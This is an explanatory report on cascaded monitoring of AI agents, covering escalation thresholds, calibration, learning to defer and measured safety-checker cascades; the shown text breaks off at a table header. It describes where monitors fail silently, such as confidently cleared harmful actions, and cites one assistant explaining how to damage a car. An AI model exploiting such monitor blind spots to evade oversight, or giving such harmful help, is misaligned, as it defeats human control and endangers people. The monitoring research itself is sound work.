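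### When the tiers have different incentives

In Garicano's model, workers and solvers all want to maximize the firm's output. Fuchs and colleagues drop this assumption and let people misrepresent what they know. Someone asking for help can make a hard question sound easy, and an expert can claim to know more than they do. The paper does not cover the separate problem of low effort.

If people buy advice only once they are stuck, the market can fail. When experts' time is scarce, people with moderate knowledge should work alone, but they are tempted to pose as experts or to sell their hard problems as easy ones. A contract made in advance, much like one inside a firm, solves this. The expert pays each worker a fixed wage plus a bonus for problems the worker solves alone, and keeps the rest of the output. More knowledgeable workers choose a lower wage and a larger bonus. Experts who overstate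 their knowledge earn less, because they fail to solve more of the problems they take on.

These contracts depend on everyone being able to see whether a problem has been solved. If experts' pay can't depend on success, the market for advice breaks down completely. A company that assigns roles to its own checkers and staff doesn't need such a market, but it faces a similar difficulty when it buys a checker or pays an outside firm for reviews. A correctly cleared case and a miss look the same at the time, so the company can't pay for correct decisions unless it checks some of them later. If it pays for closed cases, it rewards undetected errors. Judging an internal team by how few cases it escalates has the same effect.

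### When the mix of cases changes

In Garicano's model, workers know which problems are common, and the frequencies never change. In monitoring, the mix of cases changes whenever a company gives its agents new tools or replaces the model behind them. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a later version of the theory in which firms add layers of experts gradually as they get to know a technology. When a new technology replaces it, the old knowledge becomes obsolete and the firm has to start again. Companies replace AI models often, so a monitoring system may spend much of its time in the early stage of building these layers.

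Whether anyone notices the checkers failing depends on how they fail. Suppose 1% of the invented firm's actions are suddenly of an unfamiliar kind. If the checkers recognise that they can't judge these actions, they send the reviewers 1,000 extra cases a day, five times what the reviewers can read. The overload is disruptive but obvious. If the checkers clear the new actions by mistake, the reviewers' workload doesn't change, so the firm can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

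### What the model can still settle

The theory still supports putting cheap tiers first and having them settle the common cases, with an exception for rare kinds of harm that are too serious to risk missing. It also predicts whether a change in costs should move work to higher or lower tiers. The exact share of work it gives each tier is less trustworthy, because it depends on the exponential curve and on workers knowing when they are stuck.

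A company cannot use Garicano's model to choose the score above which a checker should escalate a case. Workers in the model either know the answer or know that they don't, so they never have to decide how sure they need to be. A checker produces a score, and some harmless cases score higher than some harmful ones. If a company escalates everything above 0.1 instead of everything above 0.3, it will catch some harmful cases it would have missed, but its reviewers will also have more harmless ones to read. How many of each it gets depends on how the scores are spread and whether they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often cases turn out to be harmful, and the model includes neither factor.

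## At what score should a checker pass a case up?

Setting a threshold means deciding how likely a mistake must be before it is worth paying someone else to look. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input at a fixed cost. The system should decline whenever the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of declining. If a mistake costs $100 and declining costs $20, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%.

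When there are only two possible answers, the rule creates a band of probabilities in which the system declines to answer. In the example, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability outside this band. For instance, 88% and 96% both lead to yes.

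DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to AI agents. An agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, a checker should be at least 75% sure before it decides a case itself. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-moderation system in which a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by Chow's rule the system should trust its model whenever confidence is above 36%. The best threshold in practice was nearer 50%. Part of the gap may come from the paper's cost formula, which counts errors twice by charging for each one that gets through and giving a credit for each one a reviewer catches.

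Chow's rule assumes that whoever takes the case gets it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for an agent that can hand its task to a more capable one. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its chance of being right is below the helper's chance minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. If the helper is right 90% of the time and the penalty for asking is 5% of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 85%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task because handing over also spares the agent the remaining steps.

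### Answering fewer cases to make fewer mistakes

Chow's rule is the starting point of selective prediction. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that gives the answer and one that decides whether to give it. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers. Risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if all errors are equally bad. Requiring more confidence lowers coverage and usually lowers risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

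*Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives two points on such a curve. Jev is a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, tested on 31 benchmarks. Its median accuracy was 79.3% when it decided every case and 93.3% when it decided only the half it was most confident about.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether a classifier could avoid all mistakes by declining to answer some cases. They assumed that some rule fits the data perfectly and that the classifier has to find it from examples. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the classifier can keep every rule that fits the examples and answer only when they all agree. It then never errs, and it declines less often as it sees more examples. But if there are infinitely many candidates, even rules as simple as a straight line between two groups, in the worst case it has to decline everything. A company that tolerates almost no misses may likewise have to escalate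 almost everything.

Plain error rates are misleading when harm is rare. In the hypothetical firm, where 100 of 100,000 daily actions are harmful, a checker that cleared everything would have full coverage and an error rate of only 0.1%, but it would miss every harmful action. Misses must therefore be weighted more heavily than false alarms when calculating the risk on the curve.

Chow's rule doesn't strictly require companies to put a price on a leaked database, which they may struggle to do. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of stating the problem. A designer can set a penalty for declining, set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold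 and decline when it is above.

### The two thresholds for monitoring

A checker that can let a case through, block it or escalate it needs two thresholds. Doctors choose similarly between leaving a patient untreated, testing and treating at once. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease for this choice. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

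The same derivation works for monitoring. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, M the cost of a miss, B the cost of blocking a harmless case, r the cost of a review, and s the share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise. Suppose for now that reviewers never block a harmless case. With the invented firm's prices (M = $10,000, B = $200, r = $20 and s = 0.8), the three choices cost:

| Choice | Expected cost | When p is 1% |
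|---|---|---|
| Let through | pM | $100 |
| Block | (1 − p)B | $198 |
| Escalate | r + p(1 − s)M | $40 |

Escalating is cheaper than letting the case through when r + p(1 − s)M is less than pM, which means

p > r / (sM) = 20 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.25%.

It is cheaper than blocking when r + p(1 − s)M is less than (1 − p)B, which means

p < (B − r) / (B + (1 − s)M) = 180 / 2,200, or about 8.2%.

Reviewers should therefore get the cases with a probability of harm between 0.25% and 8.2%. Without reviewers, the firm would need only one threshold, B/(B + M), and would block everything above about 2%.

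This band is far below 50% because a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. A checker should pass a case up even when it is 99% sure that the action is harmless, since a 1% chance of harm is four times the lower threshold.

Nearly half of the cases that now reach the invented firm's reviewers are harmful, so most of them probably lie above the band. The first checker's flags fit the band much better, because on average 1.8% of them are harmful, but there are far too many for the present staff to read.

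Reviewers sometimes block harmless cases. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for medical thresholds that account for both false alarms and the cost of the test. If the firm's reviewers wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases, these formulas would narrow the band to between 0.5% and 7.3%. The lower threshold doubles because nearly all the cases near it are harmless, so the 10% chance of a $200 mistake adds an average of about $20 to the $20 cost of each review.

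Passing a case to a second checker is worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm than sending it straight to a person. In the invented firm, a call to the second checker costs $0.05, and the checker flags 2% of harmless cases for a $20 review. Each harmless case sent up therefore costs about $0.45 on average, mostly for reviewers' time. If the second checker catches 90% of harmful cases and reviewers recognise 80% of those, passing a case up is worthwhile when its probability of harm is above about 0.006%, one-fortieth of the threshold for sending it straight to a person.

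### What moves the band

| Change from the running prices | Let through below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 8.2% |
| A miss costs $1,000 | 2.5% | 45% |
| A miss costs $100,000 | 0.025% | 0.9% |
| A wrongful block costs $50 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| A wrongful block costs $2,000 | 0.25% | 49.5% |
| Reviewers recognise 50% of harmful cases | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Reviewers recognise 95% of harmful cases | 0.21% | 26% |

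The cost of a miss shifts the whole band. The cost of a wrongful block affects only the upper threshold, because at the lower one the firm is choosing between reviewing the case and letting it through. Better reviewers widen the band mostly at the top. When a case has an 8% chance of being harmful, a reviewer's one-in-five chance of missing the harm is a serious expense. Cutting that chance to one in twenty makes review worthwhile for much more suspicious cases.

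If a wrongful block costs less than about $25, the band disappears and the firm should never pass a case to a reviewer. The checker can simply block on weak suspicion. Claude Code may be close to this situation, because a wrongful block there usually means a single retry.

A firm that has never estimated the cost of a miss can also use the formula to work out the cost implied by its current threshold. With $20 reviews and reviewers who recognise 80% of harmful cases, escalating only cases above 5% implies that a miss costs $500. Managers who think that figure is far too low for their agents have a reason to lower the threshold.

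### Severe and irreversible actions

When each kind of miss is given its own cost, the band of scores that justifies a review varies widely. If an agent deletes a file that someone can restore from a backup for $100, the band runs from 25% to 82%. If the repair costs less than $25, a review is never worth paying for. If the agent might leak a customer database, a much smaller suspicion justifies a review. Reversible harm is cheap to fix only if someone notices it in time, so the $100 figure assumes that somebody notices the file is missing while the backup still exists.

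Official guidance follows the same logic but usually sorts actions by type instead of by score. Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, for instance, organisations should require human approval at set checkpoints, especially before sensitive actions. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits. Reid and colleagues give the Australian government similar advice. For some actions, such rules amount to setting the lower threshold at zero.

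If a miss would cost $10 million, the lower threshold is one in 400,000. A company would need an enormous number of labelled cases to test whether a checker can tell a probability of one in 400,000 from one in 40,000. It is easier to recognise that an action would transfer money or delete a production database, and to escalate every action of that kind.

This approach works poorly for severe cases. When a miss costs $100,000, the upper threshold falls to 0.9%, because reviewers overlook one harmful case in five. Above that score, blocking a case is better than sending it to an ordinary reviewer. Human approval works better for such actions if the review is more thorough and the action is valuable enough to justify it. With the same cost for a miss, if a $100 review recognises 99% of harmful cases and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs $2,000, cases scoring between 0.1% and 63% should go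 to review.

### When the scores are wrong

All these thresholds assume calibrated scores. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule when the scores are only estimates, which in practice they always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

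In monitoring, a bias of one percentage point is large. If the first checker understated every probability by a point, an action with a 1% chance of harm would score zero and go through, at an expected cost of $100 instead of $40. If it overstated them by a point, ordinary actions would score above the lower threshold of 0.25%, and the firm would escalate nearly all of its 100,000 actions a day. A checker that reports whole percentages can't express that threshold.

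A common source of bias is a difference in prevalence between the training data and real traffic. Suppose a developer calibrates a checker on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In the invented firm, the odds of harm are 1 to 999, so a case's true odds are its score, converted to odds, divided by 999. A score of 50% then means a probability of only 0.1%. To escalate cases with a probability of harm between 0.25% and 8.2%, the firm would need score thresholds of about 71% and 98.9%. If it used 0.25% and 8.2% as the score thresholds, it would block many actions that were less likely to be harmful than the average one.

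Jev has this kind of problem. *Just Ask Jev* found that its probabilities were calibrated across all the benchmarks pooled together, but not within most individual benchmarks. On a typical benchmark, Jev's average probability was 12.5 percentage points away from the true share of positive cases, even though Jev ranked cases well. Estimating the prevalence from the scores alone made the results worse.

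A few labelled cases can help more. Fitting the threshold to labels raised Jev's median F1 from 0.71 to 0.82, and ten labels were enough to reach 0.79. (F1 combines the share of positive cases caught with the share of flags that are right.) The gain came mostly from four benchmarks on which Jev scored nearly everything too low. More labels also reduce escalation. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge passes a case to GPT-6 unless it is confident in its own verdict. With 96 labelled cases to set the threshold, the system had to allow a wide margin for chance and escalated 32% of cases. With 384, it escalated 13%, and its error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

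Overconfidence is harder to repair. Guard models are language models trained to classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several of them made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the better guard models had an expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, above 10 percentage points.

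Newer guard models still vary. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared guard models on a range of safety benchmarks. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, but its average gap was 13.8 points, against 8.75 for Lek and colleagues' own model. Both figures are averages over the whole scale, on test sets with many unsafe cases, so they are weak evidence of whether a score of 0.25% is accurate. The invented firm needs accuracy most in that part of the scale.

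No practical threshold catches an error when the checker is highly confident and gives no sign that it is wrong, and rescaling the scores doesn't help if the cases stay in the same order. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves this for tools that predict violent reoffending, which is also rare. Rescaling can make the probabilities match how often the event happens, but a score that only triples the odds will raise a 2% risk to about 6% on any scale.

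### Asking a model how sure it is

Many companies use language models through a service that doesn't reveal internal probabilities. They can still ask the model to decide when to escalate, or ask how confident it is and apply a threshold to the answer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the first option on eight models, with tasks such as predicting loan approvals and toxic comments. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, to separate the models' caution from their knowledge of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was 53%, while four other models still escalated at least half the time at 90%. Without this information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling one small model that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from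 62% to 64%, but the share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length.

Training that model on worked cost calculations brought it to almost 100% when it was told the accuracy, but only to about 84% when it had to guess the accuracy. The arithmetic of Chow's rule is therefore easy to teach, and a company can do it outside the model anyway, but it is difficult to know the chance of being wrong.

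Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested the second option on 2,100 scoring decisions from Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Each decision concerned whether a high-school student had shown understanding of a mathematical idea in a conversation with a chatbot. Three experts judged every case, and the majority view counted as correct. A small model gave its verdict, then stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict was right. If the probability was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company decided instead. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

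| Models | Threshold | Escalated | Cost saved | Agreement: small model | Agreement: cascade | Agreement: large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 77% | 7% | 76% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT | 80% | 47% | 49% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini | 99% | 13% | 81% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The savings are relative to using the large model for everything. The Claude and GPT cascades had no statistically detectable loss of agreement, although the margin of error for Claude allows a loss of up to 0.039. The Gemini cascade lost accuracy, and no threshold brought the loss within the 0.02 limit.

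Gemini's small model was about 99% confident on average when the experts agreed and 98% when they didn't, but it was right only 89.5% of the time. It used just three different confidence values across all 2,100 decisions, which was a more basic problem than the poor calibration Burleigh blames for the loss. Even a threshold of 99% left 87% of the decisions with the small model, including many of its mistakes, and the scores were almost no help in telling those mistakes from correct verdicts.

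GPT's small model was also badly calibrated, but it was underconfident rather than overconfident. It was right 88% of the time, while its average confidence was about 82%. Its confidence still tended to be lower when it was wrong, so the cascade could find most of the mistakes, but only by sending nearly half of all decisions to the large model.

Gemini and Claude differ less than it appears from the significance tests. The Gemini cascade closed about 60% of the gap between its small and large models, and the Claude cascade closed about half of a much smaller gap. But Claude's threshold was the cheapest that met the target, and a higher one would have sent more of the doubtful cases to the large model. With Gemini, the only step left was to send every case to the large model.

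## Should a checker pass up what it is unsure of, or what the next tier would judge better?

A calibrated score shows how likely a checker is to be wrong about a case, but not whether the next tier would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that looks for melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. When the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass patients on even if it is fairly confident.

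Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. The system learns from records of an expert's decisions as well as its own, and hands over cases the expert is likely to judge better. They prove that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for declining to answer, is a special case of learning to defer that applies when the expert does equally well on everything.

One test of the idea used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The simulated decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but 30% of its decisions about younger defendants were deliberately reversed, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to pass up more of the older defendants' cases than the younger ones'. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, so a next tier that is less accurate on average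 can still be worth consulting on the right cases.

### The optimal rule

If all errors are equally bad, a checker should pass a case up when

next tier's chance of being right − cost of asking > checker's own chance of being right.

Both chances are for this particular case. The cost is on the same scale, so at a cost of 0.05, asking must raise the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the rule for an expert who costs nothing to ask. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves it with the cost included.

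In the previous section's example, where the helper is right 90% of the time and asking costs five points, the threshold was 85%. If the 90% is only an average, that threshold goes wrong in both of these invented cases:

| Case | Checker is right | Next tier is right | With the 85% threshold | With the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure shell command | 60% | 55% | Pass up | Keep |
| Email to an unfamiliar address | 90% | 99% | Keep | Pass up |

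The next tier is no better than the checker at judging the shell command, so passing the command up incurs a five-point penalty and makes a right answer less likely. Passing up the email is worthwhile because the next tier can look up the address in the client list. That raises the chance of a right answer by nine points, which is more than the five-point penalty.

The same reasoning applies when a miss costs far more than a false alarm. The previous section assumed that the invented firm's reviewers recognise 80% of harmful cases of every kind. Suppose instead that they recognise 95% of data leaks but only 10% of subtle sabotage in code, and that the checker gives a suspected case of each a 5% chance of being harmful. On average, letting either case through costs $500 and blocking it costs $190. Sending it to a reviewer costs an average of $45 for the suspected leak and $470 for the suspected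 sabotage. The firm should therefore send the suspected leak to a reviewer and block the suspected sabotage, although both have the same score.

### Training the checker with the expert in mind

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier's limited capacity isn't used on cases the expert will handle. In their simplest example, there are two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, one line has to fit both groups and probably suits neither. Training it with the expert means the line can be fitted to the smaller group, since the expert handles the larger one. Garicano's rule that layers shouldn't duplicate each other's knowledge has the same logic.

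Joint training helps most when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten types of object, it reached 70% accuracy. Training separate models of the classifier's and the expert's reliability, then comparing them, reached 62%.

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) traces a weakness of joint training to the fixed penalty for asking the expert. When that penalty is above zero, the usual training methods treat every possible answer as partly correct. Suppose the right answer is certain, the expert gets it wrong, and the penalty is 0.1. With 100 possible answers, the ideal score for the right one is only 10%, against about 1% for each of the others. A classifier with limited data can easily confuse scores that close. With two possible answers, the right one would still score 92%, so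 a monitor that only separates harmful from harmless cases should suffer much less.

They leave the trained model as it is and add a deferral rule afterwards. One version estimates the model's and the expert's chances of error and compares them after adding the cost of asking the expert, so a company can change that cost without retraining anything. Another trains only the part that decides when to defer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* found another problem with Mozannar and Sontag's joint method, which doesn't give calibrated probabilities that the expert is right. A company needs those probabilities to compare the benefit of asking with the cost.

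Adding a rule after a checker is trained is also likely to suit monitoring better. Many companies buy their checkers or already use them. A checker trained jointly with a team of reviewers may never have learned the cases they handled, which would be a problem if the team became overloaded.

### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that routing by the checker's confidence alone works as well as the optimal rule if it ranks cases in the same order as the benefit of passing them up. This happens, for example, when the next tier is equally reliable on every case, because then only the checker's own chance of being wrong varies.

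Passing up the cases a checker is least sure of works poorly when the next tier is a specialist. In one test, a small image classifier could pass images to a larger one that had been trained on every dog picture in the collection but few other pictures. The small classifier was often unsure about images that weren't dogs, so routing by confidence sent them to a model that was even worse at classifying them. A learned rule sent mainly dog pictures and got more correct answers from the same number of calls. A company would face the same problem if its second checker were trained only on cyberattacks.

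Some cases are too ambiguous for any tier to judge. Jitkrittum and colleagues simulated this by giving random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. The small model had low confidence on these images and passed them up, but the larger model could only guess too. The learned rule did not pass them up, which left more calls to the larger model for other images. It also did better when rare classes became more common after training, because the larger model handled those classes better.

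A learned rule adds little if the next tier is good at everything, or if the next tier's mistakes follow no pattern the checker can detect. The rule can also overfit. In one version of the dog experiment, even a very small network learned its training examples well but failed on new images.

In the recent paper *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the cheap judge's confidence was enough to decide which cases to escalate. The judge sent GPT-6 every case on which it was less than 90% confident, which came to 23% of cases. The cascade was right 90.2% of the time and cost a third as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 90.0% of the time. Spending the same money on escalating randomly chosen cases gave 89.0% accuracy.

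Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how much a confidence score contributes. It uses AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Here the positive cases are a model's correct answers. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracy of the small and the large model, and let AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the small model's confidence predicts which answers each of them gets right. Averaged over all possible escalation rates, escalating by confidence beats escalating at random by

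a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time, the large one is right 90% of the time, and the small model's confidence score predicts its own mistakes with an AUROC₁ of 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the large model's mistakes, the gain is 4.8 percentage points. If the score predicts both models' mistakes equally well, the gain falls to 2.1 points, because many of the escalated cases are hard for both models. A company that tests only how well a checker's confidence predicts its own errors can't tell which situation it is in.

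Bouchard also compared scores that predict whether the current model is right with scores that predict how much the next model would improve on it. Across five benchmarks, predicting the improvement instead changed the accuracy of two-model cascades by between −0.03 and +2.67 points. But on two of the benchmarks, a simple confidence score that needed no training did best.

The case for a learned rule looks stronger for safety checkers. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a small and a large version of the same guard model. On one test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Using the large guard only where it was right and the small one wrong would have raised F1 to 0.81 while calling the large guard on just 5% of cases. Sending every case to the large guard falls short of this ideal because it makes some mistakes that the small one doesn't.

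Lee and colleagues trained a router to find that 5% from the small guard's internal activations. Its F1 for picking the right cases averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty. The uncertainty rule did better on one of the six. Calibrating the small guard's scores made the uncertainty rule worse, and one common method cut its F1 to 0.17. That method doesn't change the order of the cases, so the drop must have come from keeping the same cut-off after the scores changed. A company that recalibrates a checker therefore has to reset its thresholds too.

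### Predicting the value of an expert call

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies learning to defer to a monitoring cascade. A probe reads the activations of a small language model and scores every input as high-stakes (it may lead to an unsafe interaction) or low-stakes. A larger model, the expert, can replace the probe's score with its own. The method builds on an earlier cascade that sent the expert the inputs on which the probe seemed least certain.

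Pona and colleagues instead estimate each input's delegation value, which is

probability the expert gives to the right answer − probability the probe gives to the right answer.

If the probe gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the expert gives it 90%, the delegation value is +0.6. If the figures are reversed, the value is −0.6, and calling the expert does harm as well as costing money. The system can't calculate this value for a new input, because it would need the right answer and the expert's score. Pona and colleagues so calculated it for 1,380 labelled examples and trained a second probe to predict it from the same activations. The system calls the expert when the predicted value is above a threshold, which it sets on separate data using a statistical test called Learn-then-Test. The test gives a 90% chance of keeping expert calls within budget.

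The tests used four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and interactions with software tools. The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, which was much better than the probe. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B, the same small model whose activations the probe reads, and it was worse than the probe on average. Pona and colleagues compared their method with uncertainty ranking at a budget that allowed expert calls on up to 35% of inputs:

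| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

AUROC here measures how well the final scores rank high-stakes inputs above low-stakes ones, and a point is 0.01. With the strong expert, nearly all the gain came from the choice of which inputs to send. When the delegation-value probe also had to send a fixed share of each batch, it still gained 3.8 points of AUROC and the same 2.8 points of accuracy.

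A radiology report on a wrist shows how the choices differ. The probe correctly scored it as low-stakes, but the expert was almost certain that it was high-stakes. Uncertainty ranking placed the report 24th in a batch of 128, high enough to send it to the expert at a 20% budget and risk replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The delegation-value probe predicted a value of −0.66 and did not send the report. This is weaker evidence against using confidence than it seems, because the ranking measures how close a score is to the middle of the batch. The probe that scored the report had given it only a 5% chance of being high-stakes, so a rule that kept every input on which that probe was at least 90% sure would have kept it too.

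In the other, more troubling input, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe gave a very high probability that the conversation was low-stakes, so uncertainty ranking placed it 100th, too low to be sent to the expert. The delegation-value probe did send it, and the expert classified it correctly. Any rule based on confidence would have missed this error. A second probe can catch such errors because it learns from past mistakes which confident scores are likely to be wrong.

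The choice of inputs also changed how the budget was spread across datasets. At a 20% budget with the strong expert, the new method sent the expert 32% of the online-harm conversations and 8% of the tool interactions, while uncertainty ranking sent 11% and 35%. The expert's average advantage was more than twice as large on the online-harm conversations as on the tool interactions, so uncertainty ranking used much of its budget on cases where the expert had less to add.

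With the weak expert, the average delegation value was negative on all four datasets. The method still found inputs in each dataset where the expert was better on average, although it failed to do so in one of the three training runs for clinical notes.

### Why spending levels off

Uncertainty ranking is a top-k rule, meaning that it sends the expert a fixed number of inputs from every batch, even if the expert can improve on the probe's scores for only a few of them. At a budget of 100%, every top-k rule sends everything, so if the expert's scores replace the probe's, the result is no better than using the expert alone. This holds even if the rule ranks inputs by their true delegation values.

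Calibrate-Then-Delegate can leave part of its budget unused, because before choosing a threshold it discards any that would call the expert more often without improving results on held-out data. With the weak expert, it called on no more than about 35% of inputs, however large the budget. At a budget of 80%, uncertainty ranking made more than twice as many calls and was less accurate. With the strong expert, more calls were useful, so the number of calls levelled off at a higher budget.

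If spending levels off well below the budget, the expert at the next tier isn't good enough to justify more calls, and the monitoring team would probably do better to spend the money on a better expert. A fixed quota hides this because it sends the expert the same number of cases whether or not the calls help.

These results come from easier conditions than those of most monitoring. Half of the test inputs were high-stakes, whereas only one action in a thousand is harmful in the invented firm. The delegation value also counts misses and false alarms as equally bad, so a firm would have to weight each by how much it matters. The predictions were rough, with a rank correlation with the true values of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one (1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 a random one). The gains show that even a rough prediction can work better than uncertainty for choosing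 which cases to pass up, at least when the expert is better at some kinds of cases than others.

### The price of the better rule

A confidence rule requires only data on how often the checker is right. A rule based on delegation value also requires records of what the next tier decided, and the right answers. Those decisions are cheap to collect if the next tier is a language model. At the invented firm's price of $0.05 a call, running the second checker on 1,380 examples would cost $69. Having reviewers judge the same examples at $20 each would cost $27,600 and take all of their time for a week.

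The firm's old review records aren't enough, because they cover only the cases that the checkers escalated. They leave out cases that a checker confidently cleared, where the better rule could catch silent errors. A random sample would include such cases, but 1,380 random actions would contain only one or two harmful ones, so the firm would have to add harmful cases from past incidents or deliberate tests. It would also have to determine the right answers independently, since a reviewer's decision can't show whether the reviewer was right.

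Some methods need fewer records. Mozannar and Sontag used ordinary people's labels for 5,000 images to predict when a typical person would be wrong, then applied those predictions to 50,000 more images. The combined system was 96.3% accurate, compared with about 95.2% for a person alone. However, it passed nearly half of the images to the person, and the experiment set no penalty for doing so.

When several experts are available, the usual training methods query all of them on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that queries at most one expert per example, and is more likely to query one when the routing rules still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

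*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) goes further and describes a method that learns each expert's habits from a few past decisions, in one setting from only 20 labelled images per expert. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about some types of image and always wrong about the rest. Real reviewers are less consistent, and they change as they gain experience or get tired, so 20 decisions would reveal much less about them.

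Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. A firm could start more simply by measuring how often its reviewers recognise harm in each broad kind of case. Reviewing fifty known harmful cases of each of five kinds would cost $5,000. That would easily reveal a gap as wide as recognising 95% of data leaks but 10% of sabotage, though not which individual cases reviewers find hard.

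## What have automated cascades achieved in tests and in use?

Developers have measured several cascades that use only automated checkers. Where they compared costs, the cascade was much cheaper than running the costlier checker on everything. Some cascades also made fewer mistakes than the costlier checker and some made many more, depending largely on what the cheap tier is allowed to decide by itself.

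### Five cascades

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect cyberattack requests. A probe scores each request, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash decides those that score between two thresholds. The simplest version sends Gemini every request whose score is within a fixed distance of one cut-off. Setting the two thresholds separately allows a better trade-off between cost and error, because wrongly clearing a request and wrongly blocking one aren't equally harmful.

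*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to block conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the conversation too. The probe can clear a conversation by itself, but the system blocks one only after combining both scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe's.

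Calibrate-Then-Delegate improved on an earlier cascade from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The earlier cascade ranks a batch of conversations by the probe's score, sends those nearest the middle to a language model, and averages the two scores.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade for monitoring coding agents. The first tier uses 847 text patterns to give each step of an agent's work a confidence score between 0 and 1. It settles steps that score 0.80 or above, or 0.40 or below, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the rest.

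The fifth cascade is the quick and slow stages of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic tested separately and together.

| Cascade | Share escalated | Cost compared with the costlier checker alone | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
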